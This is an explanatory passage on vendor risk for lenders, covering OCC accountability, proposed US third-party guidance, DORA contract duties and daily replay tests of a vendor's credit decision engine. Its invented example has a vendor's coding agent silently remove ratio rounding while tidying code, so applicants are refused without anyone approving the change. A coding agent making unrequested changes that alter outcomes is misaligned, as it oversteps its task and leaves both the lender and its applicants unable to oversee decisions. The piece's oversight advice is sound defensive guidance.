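Many lenders get their decision engine or credit scores from a vendor, which may change either without touching the lender's own files. Suppose the invented lender uses a hosted engine that rounds ratios to whole percentages, so a ratio of 38.4% passes a cap of 38%. The vendor's coding agent then removes the rounding while tidying the code. The lender now refuses the applicant with a ratio of 38.4%, although nobody there proposed, tested or approved a change. Lenders that bought scores from Equifax in March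 2022 were in a similar position.

Greenberg Traurig reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank that outsources generally remains accountable for the risks. The same applies when the vendor builds its product on a language model from another company that has no contract with the bank. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* describes vendors adding agents or switching models under contracts signed before those features existed. The lender may first learn of the change from its applicants.

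US agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors because, they say, banks and others often applied it too broadly, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. Comments were due by 16 November 2026, and the final version would not be enforceable either. Under the proposal, a bank could accept some remaining risk where it has few alternatives or where reducing the risk is impractical. This is realistic for a small bank that has only one possible supplier and therefore little bargaining power. But when a bank accepts the risk of a faulty update, some of the harm falls on its applicants.

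DORA is stricter, since it makes a bank fully responsible at all times for its legal obligations when it uses a technology supplier. Contracts for services that support critical or important functions must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the agreed service. This may not cover the removal of rounding, because the engine would still run quickly and without interruption. The lender has to ask separately for notice of changes that could alter decisions.

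A useful contract would give the lender advance notice of such changes, a test copy of the new version, time to run a replay, and a right to postpone the update. Mayer Brown also advises banks to apply change control whenever a provider's agent is given more access or autonomy, and to require reports when an agent acts outside its authority. The lender needs enough of the vendor's logs to reconstruct a decision, because the lender, not the vendor, has to explain a refusal.

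Some vendors will not agree to all of this, and others will break the agreement by accident. To protect itself, the lender can run a fixed set of invented applications through the vendor's current software every day, in a test mode that makes no credit bureau enquiries. The set should include applicants at and just beside each cut-off, such as one with a ratio of 38.4%. If a result changes on a day when the lender has released no software changes, staff can ask the vendor what it altered and send similar applications to a person until they find out.
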